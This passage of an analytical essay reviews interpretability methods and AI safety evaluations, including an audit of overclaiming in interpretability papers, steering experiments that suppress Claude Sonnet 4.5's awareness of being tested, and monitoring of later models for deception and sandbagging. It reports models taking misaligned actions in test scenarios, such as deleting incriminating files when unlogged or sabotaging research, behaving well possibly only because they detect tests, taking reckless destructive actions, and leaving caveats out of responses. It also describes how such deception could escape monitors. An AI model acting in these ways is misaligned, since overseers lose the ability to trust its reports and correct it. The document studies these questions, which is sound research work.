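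Their argument draws on their own work with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving technical measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a network's activations, but felt they had learned little about whether the method was useful. They learned more by testing a practical prediction. They had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this turned out to be mostly false. They then gave the work a lower priority.

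Joshi and colleagues interpret the same kind of failure differently. In their view, the training data never determined which features would carry over to new data, so a good score on familiar data was not evidence about unfamiliar data. They argue that a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the file example, "deletions go through A" and "deletions go through A or B" both predict a perfect score on the A-only test set, but only the second predicts the 100 misses.

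Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can mislead, giving the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for flaws in the proxy and testing on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable review, objects that they do not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy has silently stopped tracking the goal.

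Listing rival explanations answers part of this objection, because the researcher can then see which different data to collect. To choose between the two accounts of the deletions, for example, the researcher needs runs in which A is inactive. The method works only for rivals that someone has thought of or that belong to a class someone can search. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they also rely on assumptions that may fail once a model is in use.

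Joshi and colleagues have the better argument about what success at a proxy task proves. But a safety claim only requires the evidence to identify the answer to the developer's question, even if several explanations still fit.

### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability researchers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 and rated each claim twice on Pearl's ladder, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording asserted. Ablation and patching, for example, can establish the effect of an intervention. They put phrases such as "encodes" and "the circuit" on the top rung because these can imply that a mechanism is necessary or unique.

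Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 per cent) used wording above the level of the method. The gap was one rung for 76 of them and two rungs for 23. The average rate per paper was 64 per cent in circuit discovery work and 35 per cent in applied work. Claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere.

These figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations under human oversight, and the team checked only 43 claims, from 12 papers, against the originals. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then reclassified all the claims. Their agreement about the strength of the wording fell short of the standard the team had set in advance. With a fixed prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 41.9 per cent of the claims.

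The coding rules are also strict. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung, and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper mentioned elsewhere that other circuits might exist. Treating the most conventional phrases more leniently lowers the overall rate to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues do not seem to have settled how to read such phrases. Their checklist for other researchers classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, the lowest rung, so a researcher could follow the checklist and still fail the audit.

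Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong. They sampled research papers, so the rate does not apply to developers' safety documents, which have to be examined case by case.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful interpretability is Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could benefit by misbehaving, for instance by deleting incriminating files while nobody was logging its actions. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of them. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but more than 80 per cent of its responses included a remark that the scenario might be a test. It might have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

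Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested. The researchers chose 14 directions in its activation space. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and another a real one. They then steered the model by pushing its activations away from a chosen direction at every token.

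Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 or 9 per cent of the scenarios. For most directions, the rate was 1 to 5 per cent or zero. Suppressing ten random autoencoder features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. This claim about the model's reasons rests on removals that had an effect. Redundancy does little to weaken it, since a backup usually hides an effect instead of creating one. The claim still calls for caution because Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, and because the random features were matched in strength only to the autoencoder features, not to the four directions that came from pairs of prompts.

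Other tests showed smaller effects. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic called these results positive signs that Sonnet 4.5 was "genuinely fairly aligned" and that evaluation awareness was not the only reason for its good behaviour.

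This second conclusion rests on reported results in which removing single directions had little effect. If the model has several ways of recognising a test, and any one of them is enough to make it behave well, removing them one at a time will have little effect. These results therefore cannot distinguish a model that behaves well whether or not it recognises a test from one that has several ways to recognise a test.

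Anthropic also ran the experiment on an earlier snapshot from the model's training. In that snapshot, almost every direction reduced mentions of testing to zero, and misaligned actions rose by more than in the final model, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic took this as a sign that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. But later training could also have given the model more ways to recognise a test, so that suppressing one made less difference. Anthropic had found that representations related to evaluation awareness became more prominent over training, which is consistent with both explanations.

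Suppressing several directions together would help decide between these accounts. The experiment would need a comparison with equally strong pushes along several random directions, because a stronger push does more damage to the model's reasoning. It would also need a separate measure of whether the model still registered the test, because a drop in how much the model says about testing is poor evidence that the awareness has gone. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tried similar steering on that model, it mentioned testing less, but its unspoken awareness was much less affected.

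Suppression in Opus 4.6 also modestly increased cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active when real users ask for harmful help.

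Nanda and colleagues say the work on Sonnet 4.5 revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8 per cent, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility* calls that figure more believable than zero. But the figure is close to the highest result from any steering direction, and it comes from one set of invented scenarios. The rate without any awareness could be higher if some awareness remained, or lower if steering damaged the model's reasoning. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the original rate of zero, but it does not provide an estimate to replace it.

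### Signals during reckless actions

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Based on its interpretability analyses, it also reported that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If this means that a signal for transgression is present during the actions, it is a claim of association. It can be supported without removing anything from the network, and a second representation of transgression elsewhere in the network would not make it false.

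Someone might also propose to catch reckless actions by monitoring that signal. They would need evidence that reckless actions seldom happen without the signal, and the evidence would have to come from a sample selected by what the model did. To claim that strengthening the signal would make the model more careful, they would have to intervene on the signal and let the rest of the network respond.

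### Deception that monitoring did not find

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no long-term strategic deception and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). This claim is carefully limited to what the monitoring found and does not assert that the model lacks such tendencies. Anthropic also warns that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments by hiding its intentions, and it used the model's internals as a further check.

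For this check, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description in words. The investigator looked for places where these descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written, and it found some. In one pattern, the model appeared to represent a caveat as important but left it out of its response.

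However, behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Like the test set with only A-type runs, this sample leaves out the cases that matter most. If the model could deceive people in a way that looked innocent, monitoring would not flag those transcripts and the investigator would never read them. The method also removes nothing from the model, so it does not test for backups. Its findings are evidence about what accompanies flagged behaviour, but add little to the case that hidden deception is absent. A random sample of unflagged transcripts from the final model would add more, especially if researchers mixed in planted cases to see how many the investigator caught.

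The checks may also all miss the same problems. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside assessment of an earlier model's card, points out that most of the evaluators were from the same model family as the model being evaluated, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, but it does not conclude that the model was unsafe. The same concern applies to Mythos 5.1, because Claude investigated the transcripts and grouped the findings before people reviewed them.

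Anthropic has changed its overall judgement of the risk because of its models' behaviour. In April 2026, its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
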